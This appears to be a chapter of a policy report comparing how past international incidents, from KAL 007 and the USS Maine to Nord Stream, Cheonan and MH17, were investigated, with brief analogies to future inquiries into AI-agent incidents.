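ICAO's investigators did not have the flight recorders. The first explanation they listed was that the crew had mistakenly flown almost the entire way on a constant compass heading. This turned out to be right, but they couldn't prove it at the time. In March 1984, ICAO's council voted 20 to 2, with 9 abstentions, to condemn the use of force. Martynov quotes the council's president as telling a Soviet delegate that many developing countries saw "a certain foundation" in the Soviet claim of a deliberate intrusion.

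Soviet divers had recovered the recorders in 1983, and the Soviet government kept this secret. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release* recounts that the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* uncovered the find after the Soviet Union collapsed, and that President Boris Yeltsin released a transcript of the cockpit conversation in 1992. ICAO reopened the investigation that December, and Russia handed over the tapes in January 1993.

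Four full-time and two part-time investigators did the work, with help from other ICAO staff. ICAO's *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation* (1993) is dated 28 May, about five months after the council's decision. The team held meetings in the United States, South Korea, Japan and Russia, where it questioned three of the divers, and had the tapes read in France. It also compared the tapes with air traffic recordings and Soviet military communications to check that the tapes had not been forged.

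The aircraft had kept to its heading so exactly that only the autopilot could have been flying it. ICAO concluded that the crew had either left the autopilot in the wrong mode or switched it to the navigation system when the plane was already too far off its route for the system to take over. ICAO found no sign that the crew knew they were off course or that fighters were following them, which contradicted the Soviet claim that the plane was spying. But it also found that Soviet commanders had assumed the plane was an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft, which gave little support to the charge that they had knowingly attacked an airliner. The commanders had made no radio contact and had not done everything they could to identify the plane. ICAO could not establish from the evidence how close the fighter was when it flashed its lights and fired its cannon as a warning.

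Even then, Russia did not accept the whole account. The Christian Science Monitor's *More Facts on Flight 007* criticised a Russian report that still treated the crew's error as the main cause and claimed the fighter had properly tried to make contact. ICAO's council thanked all the governments for their cooperation and closed the investigation on 14 June 1993. Few people were paying attention by then. The South China Morning Post's *KAL 007 real story* complained that no major television network had mentioned the report.

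The crisis had eased almost ten years earlier, without agreement on the facts. According to Martynov, the angry rhetoric lessened considerably after the autumn 1983 session of the UN General Assembly. In January 1984 the American and Soviet foreign ministers discussed radio beacons and better links between air traffic controllers. Later that year ICAO's members unanimously recognised that states must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Axcell notes in *Questions About KAL 007* that the Soviet Union, Japan and the United States also reached an agreement on flight safety in the North Pacific.

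Russia released the recorders because its government had changed and had less reason to protect Soviet secrets. By then the political dispute had mostly faded, so the inquiry settled a historical question. The investigators of 1983 had the right explanation, but without the recorders they couldn't convince governments that had reason to doubt it. A government accused over an AI incident could hold back an agent's transcripts just as Moscow held back the tapes.

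### The missile at Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian bombardment of Ukraine, a missile hit the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, immediately blamed Russia. The Associated Press, citing an unnamed American official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but later withdrew the story.

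Russia denied responsibility. Within hours President Joe Biden said the missile was unlikely to have been fired from Russia, given its trajectory. The next day Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. Stoltenberg added that Russia was ultimately to blame because Ukraine had been defending itself. Zelensky insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian and asked for access to the site. He soon sounded less certain, and Ukrainian experts went to Przewodów within days. In 2023 Poland's justice minister said Polish experts had confirmed the missile was Ukrainian.

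Poland and its allies made the first assessment themselves rather than through a joint review. They published little of the evidence and let Ukraine see the site only after announcing what they thought had happened. The assessment still reduced alarm because it removed NATO's reason to respond to Russia. Other governments could also find it credible because it went against the allies' known sympathy for Ukraine.

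But none of the allies wanted a war with Russia, so a stray Ukrainian missile was the most convenient explanation. If the radar data had pointed to a Russian launch, they might still have looked for a peaceful response, perhaps by treating it as an accident. The assessment made restraint much easier to defend in public, but it does not show what the allies would have done if it had obliged them to act.

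## What happens when a government refuses a joint inquiry?

A refusal leaves each government to act on its own findings, and the result depends heavily on what else divides them. The United States turned down Spain's request for a joint investigation after the battleship *Maine* exploded in 1898, and war began about two months later. India did not take up Pakistan's offer of a neutral investigation after the Pahalgam attack in 2025, and the two countries were fighting within two weeks. But no fighting followed in 2022, when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and kept Pakistan out of the inquiry. After the UN Security Council rejected a Russian proposal to investigate the Nord Stream explosions, German prosecutors continued their own investigation and eventually accused Ukraine.

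Accusers often refuse because they don't trust the accused with the evidence. In the invented port case, C might worry that B's investigators would find out which logs had survived, warn the broker and drag out the work until other countries lost interest. B might worry that inspectors looking for the broker's agent would come across unrelated spying operations, and it may not want foreigners questioning its officials even if it is innocent.

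### The USS *Maine*

The *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour on 15 February 1898. The blast killed 252 sailors immediately, and another 14 died of their wounds, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Remember the Maine*. Cuba was then a Spanish colony in revolt, and some Americans already wanted their government to intervene. The Morning Post, a North Carolina newspaper, reported that within two days General Lee, the American consul general in Havana, declined an offer of Spanish divers to help examine the wreck. The US government also declined Spain's request to join the American investigation.

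President William McKinley told Congress in March that the American inquiry had been "independently pursued", and that Spain had been given every opportunity to investigate at the same time. A separate inquiry appealed to Americans who suspected a Spanish mine, since they would hardly have trusted Spanish divers near the hull. But it also meant that neither team had to answer the other's evidence.

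The American court of inquiry consisted of naval officers, all junior to the *Maine*'s own captain until the navy put a more senior officer, Captain William Sampson, in charge. They hurried through the witnesses because of the danger of war, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!*. After 23 days they concluded that a submarine mine had set off the ship's forward ammunition stores. In findings signed by Sampson and Marix, they added that they had no evidence of who was responsible.

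Spanish investigators concluded that the explosion had started inside the ship. They had found none of the cables needed to detonate a mine electrically, and the water had been so calm that the ship was unlikely to have struck a contact mine.

The American court's caution had little effect on the public. Once the court had blamed a mine, the demand for action became overwhelming, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Introductory Essay*. Some officials were less suspicious of Spain in private. The *Journal of Secretary of the Navy John D. Long* records on 28 February that Lee was "very clearly of the opinion" that the Spanish government had no part in the explosion. On 11 April McKinley asked Congress for authority to use force in Cuba. In its resolution, Congress described the loss of the ship as the culmination of "abhorrent conditions" on the island. The United States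 declared war on 25 April.

A joint report might have made it easier for officials to voice such doubts, but it would not have resolved the conflict over Cuba. It might also have been wrong. After army engineers built a watertight wall around the wreck, a second navy board examined it in 1911 and also blamed an external explosion. In 1976 Admiral Hyman Rickover published a study attributing the sinking to an explosion in a coal bunker, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. A U.S. Navy history now says the evidence points overwhelmingly to an accident inside the ship, although some analysts still argue for a mine. It adds that poor diving technology and tension with Spain handicapped the 1898 court. A joint team would have had the same poor equipment, but its Spanish members would at least have insisted on an explanation for the missing cables.

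### The BrahMos misfire

On 9 March 2022 India fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile can carry a nuclear warhead, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The News International's *Pakistan again asks India for joint probe* reports that Pakistan's air force calculated the missile had flown 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace at three times the speed of sound and an altitude of 12,000 metres. The missile killed nobody, but Pakistan's military said it had endangered passenger flights.

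The Pakistani army announced the next day that a "super-sonic flying object" had come from India. A day later India admitted the missile was its own. It blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, called the incident "deeply regrettable" and ordered a high-level court of enquiry (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022).

Pakistan wanted a joint investigation. Its foreign ministry argued that an internal inquiry was "not sufficient" because the missile had landed on Pakistani territory, according to The Wire's *After India Orders Court of Inquiry, Pakistan Demands Joint Probe*. Pakistan also asked about India's safeguards against unauthorised launches, as Business Recorder's *Pakistan demands joint probe with India over 'accidental missile fire'* (2022) reported. These were reasonable questions from a neighbour, but answering them fully would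 have shown a nuclear rival how India stores, maintains and launches its missiles. India did not even disclose which version of the BrahMos it had fired.

India's internal inquiry finished in August. It found that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them (Kadidal, 2022). In March, India had mentioned only a malfunction. Both explanations could be partly true, but outsiders had no way to check. Pakistan rejected what it called the "purported closure" of the case (Asia News Network, *Pakistan rejects India’s ‘purported closure’ of inquiry into missile accidentally fired*, 2022) and was still asking for a joint investigation a year after the launch (Firstpost, *Pakistan demands joint probe into accidental firing of missile from India*, 2023).

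The crisis stayed small partly because of luck. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, notes that the missile hit no civilians or military targets and that Pakistan did not fire back. It also helped that India admitted the missile was its own and expressed regret. That left the two governments arguing mainly about the quality of India's safeguards, which they did not have to settle immediately. If the missile had brought down an airliner, Pakistan might have found India's account much harder to accept.

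A government can apologise this quickly only if it knows what happened. India could hardly have mistaken its own missile for someone else's, but a government may not know at first that one of its AI agents was involved in an incident.

### The Pahalgam attack

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 men at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Indian police issued wanted posters for two Pakistanis and an Indian, who they said belonged to Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan. India accused Pakistan of supporting cross-border terrorism, and Pakistan denied involvement. Within four days, soldiers were exchanging fire across the frontier, according to Gulf Today's *Pakistan ready for 'neutral probe' into Kashmir attack after India threats* (2025).

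That day Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, said his country was open to joining "any neutral, transparent, and credible investigation". He also criticised India for making "baseless allegations" without evidence, according to Dawn's *Pakistan offers to join ‘neutral’ probe into attack*. His interior minister offered to cooperate with neutral investigators from any third country, according to The Arunachal Times' *Pakistan offers to join ‘neutral, transparent’ probe in Pahalgam terror attack*. Sharif later repeated the offer in a call with Malaysia's prime minister and said India had still shared no evidence with Pakistan, according to The News International's *PM rejects bid to link Pakistan to Pahalgam incident*.

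The complaint about evidence had some basis. When Sharif first made his offer, India had not published the findings that it said linked Pakistan to the attack, as The Crossbill's *In first response to Pahalgam attack, Pakistan offers neutral, transparent investigation* pointed out.

India objected that it had tried cooperation before. Indian officials complained that Pakistan had stalled after the attacks on Mumbai in 2008 and the Pathankot air base in 2016, and had used Indian evidence to protect the suspects. India had even let Pakistani investigators visit the air base after the 2016 attack. In India's view, another investigation would give Pakistan time and information while the people behind the killings stayed free.

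Within days of Sharif's offer, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, gave his military chiefs "complete operational freedom" to choose how and when to respond, according to government sources cited by DW. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries fought until a ceasefire on 10 May.

It is hard to say whether an investigation would have prevented this. India had probably already decided that Pakistan was responsible, and a finding that named the gunmen might not have settled whether Pakistani officials had helped them. But nobody found out how much access Pakistan would have given neutral investigators.

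### The Nord Stream explosions

On 26 September 2022, explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines, which run from Russia to Germany under the Baltic Sea. Denmark, Germany and Sweden opened separate investigations. Russia, whose state-owned company Gazprom held most of Nord Stream 1, asked to take part and complained that the three countries would not share information. The three countries replied in a letter to the Security Council that they had told the Russian authorities about the investigations, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2023).

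In February 2023 Russia proposed that the UN secretary-general set up an independent commission to identify the attackers and their sponsors. By then Russia was citing an article by the American journalist Seymour Hersh, which claimed that US Navy divers had carried out the attack. The White House called the article "complete fiction".

The Council voted on 27 March. The draft needed nine votes and failed with three, from Russia, China and Brazil. The other 12 members abstained.

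Russia argued that the national investigations lacked transparency, could last years and might allow someone to "clean up the crime scene". China thought a UN commission could coordinate the existing work and make its conclusions more authoritative. Switzerland, Japan and Malta wanted the national investigations to finish first. Britain and France also questioned Russia's sincerity, because it had already said who was guilty, and the United States called the proposal an attempt to discredit the investigators, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Draft Resolution Establishing Commission to Investigate Sabotage*.

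Gabon abstained for a different reason. Its delegate said that African countries had hosted many international inquiries, and that arguments about national investigations had routinely been ignored there. He said the vote protected the sovereignty of individual states but called it "a bad day for transparency and independence". His objection also applies to AI incidents, because governments that have seen powerful countries exempt themselves may be less willing to accept a review themselves.

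Denmark and Sweden eventually closed their investigations. German investigators focused on a group of divers who had hired a yacht, the *Andromeda*, in Rostock, and said they had found traces of underwater explosives on it (DCNews, *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream*). In July 2026 prosecutors charged Serhii Kuznietsov, who was a Ukrainian officer at the time of the explosions, with leading the attack. They said he had acted on orders from Ukrainian state authorities (Ford, 2026, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*). Kuznietsov and the Ukrainian government deny involvement.

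This outcome makes the American claim that Germany's investigation was impartial more plausible, because Germany is one of Ukraine's closest allies and its prosecutors had little political reason to accuse Kyiv. But Russia was right that the work would be slow. The trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026, more than four years after the explosions. It was expected to run until February, according to *Germany puts Ukrainian on trial over Nord Stream sabotage* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026). By December, the hearings were due to continue until June 2027, according to *Следствие подвели* (Бойков and Костина, 2026) in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*.

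Courts in other countries also affected the pace. A Polish court refused to extradite a second suspect, whom Croatia later detained. A UN commission might have struggled even more, since the Russian draft only "encouraged" governments to share what they knew.

A criminal trial can also give an excluded party a small role. One of Kuznietsov's lawyers said that representatives of Gazprom, a Russian company, sat beside the prosecutors on the opening day as civil plaintiffs, according to Babel's *The trial of Ukrainian Serhiy Kuznetsov* (2026). That role gave Gazprom no control over the investigation.

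Ukraine made its own offer after the charges. On 9 July, its prosecutor general said the evidence so far did not implicate Ukraine or its officials, and proposed a joint investigation team with Germany (Taha, 2026, *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts*). The team would allow a "prompt exchange of information", according to Reuters' *Ukraine's top prosecutor says no signs of Kyiv being behind Nord Stream*. There is no public sign that Germany accepted.

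### How to recognise a serious offer

An accused government can offer a joint investigation mainly to look innocent, especially if it expects a refusal. Russia proposed one after the Salisbury poisoning in 2018 and North Korea after the Sony hack in 2014, so the offer alone is weak evidence of innocence. The offer is more convincing if the government opens its own evidence to inspection, sets a deadline and promises to accept a finding against itself.

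Most of these offers were weak by the first test. Spain's divers could have helped, but the wreck was American, and opening any Spanish records of mines in the harbour would have been a larger concession. Pakistan's demand in 2022 would have exposed far more Indian secrets than Pakistani ones. Russia's draft mainly sought evidence that Denmark, Germany and Sweden held. In 2025 Pakistan agreed to let a third country investigate, which could have been a significant concession, but in their reported remarks its ministers named no suspects, records or places that investigators could see.

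Ukraine could still make its offer more specific by releasing Kuznietsov from his duty under Ukrainian law to keep military secrets. His lawyers argued that he could not get a fair trial because of this duty, but the court rejected the argument, as Associated Press' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial* (2026) reported. If released from it, he could speak more freely about who, if anyone, gave him orders. Ukraine might reasonably hesitate to do this during a war, but the concession would be hard to dismiss as a mere gesture.

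Deadlines matter most when the accuser is preparing to retaliate. Spain almost immediately offered its divers to examine the wreck. The only deadline in Russia's draft gave the secretary-general 30 days to recommend how the commission should work. Pakistan's reported offers in 2025 had no timetable, although India was openly considering an attack. A promise to hand over specified evidence within a week would have addressed India's fear of delay more directly than a general promise to cooperate.

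Few governments promise to accept an adverse finding, though Denmark and Britain did so before the *Red Crusader* inquiry. Russia had named its culprits before the Council voted, and its ambassador said afterwards that the vote left no doubt about who was behind the attack. This gave other governments good reason to expect Russia to reject a different answer, though it doesn't prove that Russia would have. Sharif similarly called India's allegations baseless while proposing an investigation of them. Ukraine left itself slightly more room to accept a different answer in 2026, because its prosecutor said the Ukrainian investigation was incomplete. In the BrahMos case, Pakistan would have had to be willing to accept a finding that the launch was an accident.

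These signs can mislead. An innocent government may avoid specifics because it fears espionage, while a guilty one may promise full access once it has destroyed the evidence. The accuser can learn more by replying with conditions than by refusing outright. India could have asked Pakistan to detain named suspects and let investigators from an agreed country question them within ten days. If Pakistan had refused, its offer would have been much less useful as publicity. India would have had to wait those ten days and might have heard an answer it didn't want.

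## What happens when the accused government rejects the findings?

Findings that the accused government rejects seldom change its position, but they can still persuade other countries, support sanctions and give victims grounds for a court case. North Korea denied sinking the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in 2010, Syria's former government denied using sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and Russia denies responsibility for the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014. In each case the accused or its allies disputed both the evidence and the investigators' right to judge it. Investigators could answer objections to the evidence with more tests or a fuller explanation, but neither would make an inquiry neutral if the accuser's side ran it.

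### The sinking of the *Cheonan*

At 9.22 p.m. on 26 March 2010, an explosion broke the South Korean ship *Cheonan* in two near a South Korean island close to the North Korean coast, killing 46 sailors. In the confusion, another South Korean ship fired more than 130 rounds at a fast radar contact that turned out to be birds. *Letter dated 23 July 2010 from the Permanent Representative* (Rice, 2010) gave the Security Council this account in a report by the UN Command, the American-led force that oversees the 1953 Korean armistice.

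South Korea led the main investigation. Its team had 25 experts from Korean agencies, 22 military experts, three people recommended by parliament and 24 foreigners from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden, according to the Joint Civilian-Military Investigation Group's *Investigation Result on the Sinking of ROKS "Cheonan"* (2010). A separate task force handled the intelligence about submarines. The published statement said it had five member states and named the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain, but not Sweden. Experts from Sweden, the only foreign participant that was not a military ally of the United States, could therefore vouch mainly for the physical evidence.

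The investigators started with 15 possible causes and ruled out all but a moored mine and a torpedo. The bottom of the hull had bent upwards, and the explosion had cut electrical wires without leaving traces of heat. The dead had fractures and cuts but no burns. This suggested that a charge of 200 to 300 kilograms had gone off in the water beneath the ship.

On 10 May two trawlers began dragging a special net over the site, and five days later they brought up a torpedo's propellers, motor and steering section. The parts matched drawings in a brochure that North Korea had given to foreign buyers. One part was marked "No. 1" in Korean, which the investigators called consistent with the marking on a North Korean torpedo that South Korea had obtained earlier. The intelligence task force added that a few small North Korean submarines had left port two or three days before the attack and returned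 two or three days after it. On 20 May the investigators announced that the evidence pointed "overwhelmingly" to a North Korean submarine. The torpedo parts are good evidence of who made the weapon, but the investigators relied more on secret intelligence and on ruling out other navies to conclude who fired it.

### Arguments over the torpedo

Some scientists doubted the link between the torpedo parts and the ship. The investigators had found aluminium and oxygen in a residue on both, and attributed it to an explosive containing aluminium. However, X-ray diffraction, a test that detects crystals, found almost no crystalline aluminium or aluminium oxide in either sample. The investigators said the blast had cooled too fast for crystals to form. Lee and Yang (2010), in *Were the “Critical Evidence” presented in the South Korean Official Cheonan Report*, disputed the data. Cyranoski reported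 in *Did a North Korean torpedo really sink the Cheonan?* that Lee, a physicist at the University of Virginia, had heated and cooled aluminium and got mostly crystals. Lee thought a mine or a collision might have sunk the ship.

Lee and a colleague, J.J. Suh, called for a new investigation in *Rush to Judgment*. They pointed out that the South Korean team's own test explosion had produced crystalline aluminium. The Joint Civilian-Military Investigation Group replied in *Response to “Rush to Judgment”* (2010) that the test had left too little residue to remove, so investigators had scanned it while it was still stuck to an aluminium plate. They added that Lee's furnace, which held the metal at 1,100°C for 40 minutes, could not imitate an explosion that exceeds 3,000°C and lasts less than a thousandth of a second. The critics had also asked how the ink of "No. 1" survived the heat. The investigators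 answered that about four metres of battery separated the warhead from the motor section, which had filled with cold seawater.

These answers are plausible, but the official test used only 15 grams of explosive in a tank, so it did not closely reproduce a torpedo blast either. An independent laboratory could have repeated both experiments. Even without the residue evidence, the shape of the hull would still point to an explosion underneath it, though not necessarily one caused by a torpedo.

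In one poll, only 32.5 per cent of South Koreans expressed confidence in the conclusions, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Cheonan incident skepticism abounds*. Shin Sang-chul, a civilian member of the investigation team, believed that the ship had run aground and accused the government of inventing the cause. Prosecutors charged him with defamation. A court gave him a suspended prison sentence, but an appeal court acquitted him in 2020, as Lim reported in *'Cheonanham Grounding Theory' Shin Sang-chul Acquitted in Second Trial*. The prosecution gave people a reason to wonder whether other members of the team had felt free to disagree, though it did not weaken the torpedo evidence.

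### North Korea's inspectors and Russia's experts

North Korea's ambassador to the UN, Sin Son Ho, called the findings "a complete fabrication from A to Z", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference on Situation in Korean Peninsula* (2010). He said the material evidence had raised doubts even in South Korea and the United States. He also attacked the investigators' motives, claiming that Washington had used the sinking to keep its troops in Okinawa. He argued that only North Korean inspectors could establish the truth.

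North Korea had first proposed sending inspectors on the day the findings came out. South Korea told it to go through the Military Armistice Commission, which handles armistice violations. The North replied that the commission had become "nothing more than a name". The North had refused to take part since the 1990s, because the UN Command had chosen a South Korean general to lead its side. Sin (2010), in *Letter dated 6 July 2010 from the Permanent Representative*, objected that South Korea was not a party to the armistice.

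Each government proposed the forum that suited it. Direct talks would have let the North inspect the South's evidence, while the commission would have investigated the North. South Korea's defence minister compared the North's request to "a robber or a murderer insisting he must inspect the crime scene", according to The Financial Express' *N Korea warns UN not to debate ship sinking*. In these exchanges North Korea did not offer to share its submarines' logs or let anyone question their crews.

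The UN Command carried out a second investigation in late May. It took a week and relied heavily on the first team's reports and briefings, so its agreement with that team added little independent support. It set out to apply a standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, and concluded that the case met the stricter one of "beyond reasonable doubt". Officers from Sweden, Switzerland and Poland, which monitor the armistice as neutral nations, observed every stage except the intelligence briefing. The Swedish officer received an edited version of the briefing, and the other two received a selection. The officers praised the work as objective but asked for the same access to secrets as countries with troops in the UN Command. They also recommended inviting North Korea and China to pursue the investigation.

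South Korea let Russia send four submarine and torpedo experts to examine the wreck for a week. After they returned home, an anonymous navy source said that some of the arguments against North Korea were "not weighty enough", according to The Hindu's *Russian probe undercuts Cheonan sinking theory*. In July the South Korean newspaper Hankyoreh published what it described as the experts' report. According to this document, the ship touched the seabed and caught a fishing net in its propeller, and then an outside explosion, probably from a mine, sank it. Kang (2010) reported in *Seoul denies report on Russias Cheonan assessment* that a South Korean official said Moscow had not yet reached a conclusion. The Russian embassy could not confirm that the document was real.

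Russia was a good choice to provide outside experts because it had closer relations with North Korea than the other participants did. If its experts had publicly confirmed the torpedo, China would have found the finding harder to dismiss. Because Russia did not publish their conclusions, everyone else had to argue about leaks. South Korea could have made publication a condition of the visit.

### What the *Cheonan* findings achieved

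On 9 July 2010 the Security Council condemned "the attack" on the *Cheonan* without saying who had carried it out. Its statement expressed concern about the findings against North Korea and also noted North Korea's denial, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Attack on Republic of Korea Naval Ship 'Cheonan'* (2010). RNZ's *UN condemns attack on Sth Korean ship* (2010) explained that this wording got China to agree. North Korea's ambassador called the statement a "great diplomatic victory". The White House's *Statement on the UN Security Council Presidential Statement on the Cheonan* claimed that the Council's statement endorsed the findings.

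South Korea had already cut most trade with the North in May. In August the U.S. government imposed new sanctions in an order that cited the sinking, nuclear and missile tests, and other conduct. The findings therefore helped keep a coalition together. North Korea's own inspection group published a rebuttal in November, which is recorded in the United Nations' *Letter dated 2 November 2010 from the Permanent Representative* (2010). Later that month North Korean artillery shelled Yeonpyeong, another South Korean island, and killed four people. The shelling had its own immediate causes, but the inquiry had not deterred North Korea.

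### The sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun

In Syria, separate bodies determined whether chemical weapons had been used and who had used them. A fact-finding mission from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, could decide only the first question. In August 2015 the Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify the people, groups or governments responsible "to the greatest extent feasible" (*OPCW UN JIM 7th Report*, 2017). The vote was unanimous and included Russia, an ally of the Syrian government.

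On 4 April 2017 sarin, a nerve agent, killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in Syria. Three days later the United States hit a Syrian air base with missiles in response. The Wire noted that Washington believed the sarin attack had come from that base. The mechanism did not report until 26 October, so the United States could not have based its decision on the finding.

When the mechanism did report, it was "confident" that the Syrian government was responsible, according to Human Rights Watch's *Syria chemical findings demand accountability* (2017). Impurities in the sarin matched chemicals from Syria's former stockpile, Syrian aircraft had been near the town that morning, and the crater looked like one made by a bomb dropped from the air. SCM's *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017) records that Edmond Mulet, the Guatemalan diplomat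 in charge, told the Security Council the evidence was sufficient, credible and reliable.

Russia raised several objections to the method. Investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, and many of the samples had come from people in rebel territory, so the chain of custody began with witnesses who might be biased. The mechanism had gone to the Syrian air base but taken no samples there. Its own report also mentioned hospital records that showed 57 patients arriving before the attack. Poor record-keeping in an emergency could explain this, but so could a staged attack, and the mechanism had not investigated which it was.

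These were fair points about how certain the finding should be, but the explanation for not visiting is reasonable. Syria had supplied its own evidence, and nobody disputed that someone had used sarin or a similar substance, so the OPCW (2017) decided that a trip through a war zone would add too little to justify the danger. But this reasoning applied to the fact-finding mission's narrow question. A visit might have been more useful for deciding whether the chemical came from a bomb dropped by an aircraft or a device on the ground.

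The objections to the investigators were weaker. Russia accused the mechanism of serving Western governments, but the mechanism had also blamed an enemy of the Syrian government. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* lists four attacks that the mechanism attributed to the government and two that it attributed to a non-state group, Islamic State.

Russia also helped create the gaps it complained about. In April 2017 it vetoed a resolution that would have ordered Syria to hand over its flight logs and give investigators access to air bases. It vetoed an extension of the mechanism on 24 October, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun, arguing that the Council should read the report before voting. It then vetoed two more extensions in November, one for only 30 days. A rival draft that Russia supported would have made the mechanism revisit its finding, but won only four votes.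 The mechanism closed that month.

### Salisbury and the OPCW's new power

In March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia within days. More than twenty countries joined it in expelling Russian diplomats before any outside body had tested the poison.

Russia denied the attack and demanded access to the samples and the investigation. On 4 April it asked the OPCW's executive council to approve a joint British-Russian inquiry. Six countries voted for the proposal, 15 voted against and 17 abstained. Britain called the idea "perverse" and instead asked the OPCW only to identify the poison. A week after the vote, the OPCW confirmed the British laboratories' result but did not state where the poison had come from. Britain got independent support for the technical part of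 its case without showing Russia the rest of the police evidence, but Russia could still reply that no neutral body had found it responsible.

After the mechanism in Syria closed, no international body had the job of naming a culprit. Britain led a campaign to give that job to the OPCW, whose members approved the change in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame, but Russia had no veto in the OPCW.

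Syria refused to recognise the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team or let it into the country, but the team still published four reports between 2020 and 2024. It blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks near Ltamenah in March 2017, one on Saraqib in February 2018 and one on Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people. It blamed Islamic State for a mustard gas attack on Marea in 2015. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court would require.

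The Douma case also showed that an accused government can benefit from dissent among investigators. Two former OPCW inspectors disputed the fact-finding mission's report on the attack, and leaked documents cast doubt on whether the gas cylinders had fallen from the air. Russia and Syria cited both as proof of a cover-up. An internal OPCW inquiry concluded that the two men had breached confidentiality and did not have all the evidence. The attribution team later examined the alternative explanations in more detail and rejected them. That was a better answer than discrediting the inspectors, who may have been right about the evidence even if they had broken the rules.

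In response to the findings, OPCW members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation in 2021, the first time they had done this to any country. But Bashar al-Assad's government had still admitted nothing when rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The new government promised to cooperate, and OPCW teams began visiting suspected chemical weapons sites in 2025. As with the Korean airliner's flight recorders, investigators gained access only after the government that had something to hide was gone.

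### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian government. All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch. Within two weeks, before any investigator had published a finding, the European Union agreed on much tougher sanctions against Russia.

The Netherlands led two separate investigations. One, by the Dutch Safety Board, examined the cause of the crash. In October 2015 the board reported that a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile, had been fired from somewhere within a 320-square-kilometre area of eastern Ukraine. It did not ask who had fired the missile, because under international aviation rules such an inquiry exists to prevent future accidents. It also criticised Ukraine for leaving the airspace open to airliners during the fighting.

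A Joint Investigation Team of Dutch, Australian, Belgian, Malaysian and Ukrainian police and prosecutors conducted the criminal investigation. In 2016 it concluded that the launcher had come from Russia and returned there after the attack, and in 2018 it traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade based in Kursk. The team relied on intercepted calls, photographs, videos and witnesses.

This kept the question of the weapon apart from the question of guilt, and the argument about the weapon narrowed. Russia's defence ministry first suggested that a Ukrainian fighter jet had been close to the airliner. By 2015 the Buk's Russian manufacturer agreed that a Buk missile had hit the plane, but it placed the launch near a village it believed Ukrainian forces had held. In 2018 the ministry produced documents that it claimed showed the missile had gone to a Ukrainian unit in Soviet times. Investigators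 could test each of these claims against the wreckage and other records.

Russia's complaint about the team's membership was harder to answer. Ukraine also had Buk missiles, which made it a possible suspect, yet it belonged to the team and supplied many of the intercepted calls. Leaving Ukraine out would have made it hard to get the evidence its police controlled. Malaysia was also a member, and in 2019 its prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, called the charges against the suspects politically motivated, though Malaysian prosecutors continued to support the investigation.

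In July 2015 Russia vetoed a proposal for a UN tribunal, arguing that it would be premature and political. Eleven of the 15 members of the Security Council had supported the proposal. The countries on the investigation team then agreed to hold the trial in the Netherlands. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians, Igor Girkin and Sergei Dubinsky, and a Ukrainian separatist, Leonid Kharchenko, of murder and sentenced them to life in prison in their absence. It acquitted another Russian, Oleg Pulatov, for lack of evidence that he had contributed to the launch. Pulatov was the only defendant who had sent lawyers.

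The judges also found that Russia had controlled the separatists' self-declared republic since May 2014. They thought the missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but ruled that this did not excuse the killings. In early 2023 the investigators reported "strong indications" that President Vladimir Putin had approved the supply of the weapon, but they did not have enough evidence for further prosecutions and suspended the investigation.

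### International rulings against Russia

Two international rulings followed in 2025. On 12 May the council of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands against Russia. It was the council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between member states, according to ICAO (2025). The complaint relied on Article 3bis of the main aviation treaty, which bans the use of weapons against civil aircraft, according to JURIST's *Russia files appeal against UN Aviation Council MH17 decision* (2025). ICAO's members adopted the ban in 1984, after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner. The 1983 inquiry into that shooting helped to produce the ban, even though it failed to satisfy Moscow.

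In July the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible. It found that Russia had violated the victims' right to life, failed to investigate properly and added to the families' suffering. The court could still judge events from before Russia left its jurisdiction in 2022. The Kremlin's spokesman called the judgment "null and void".

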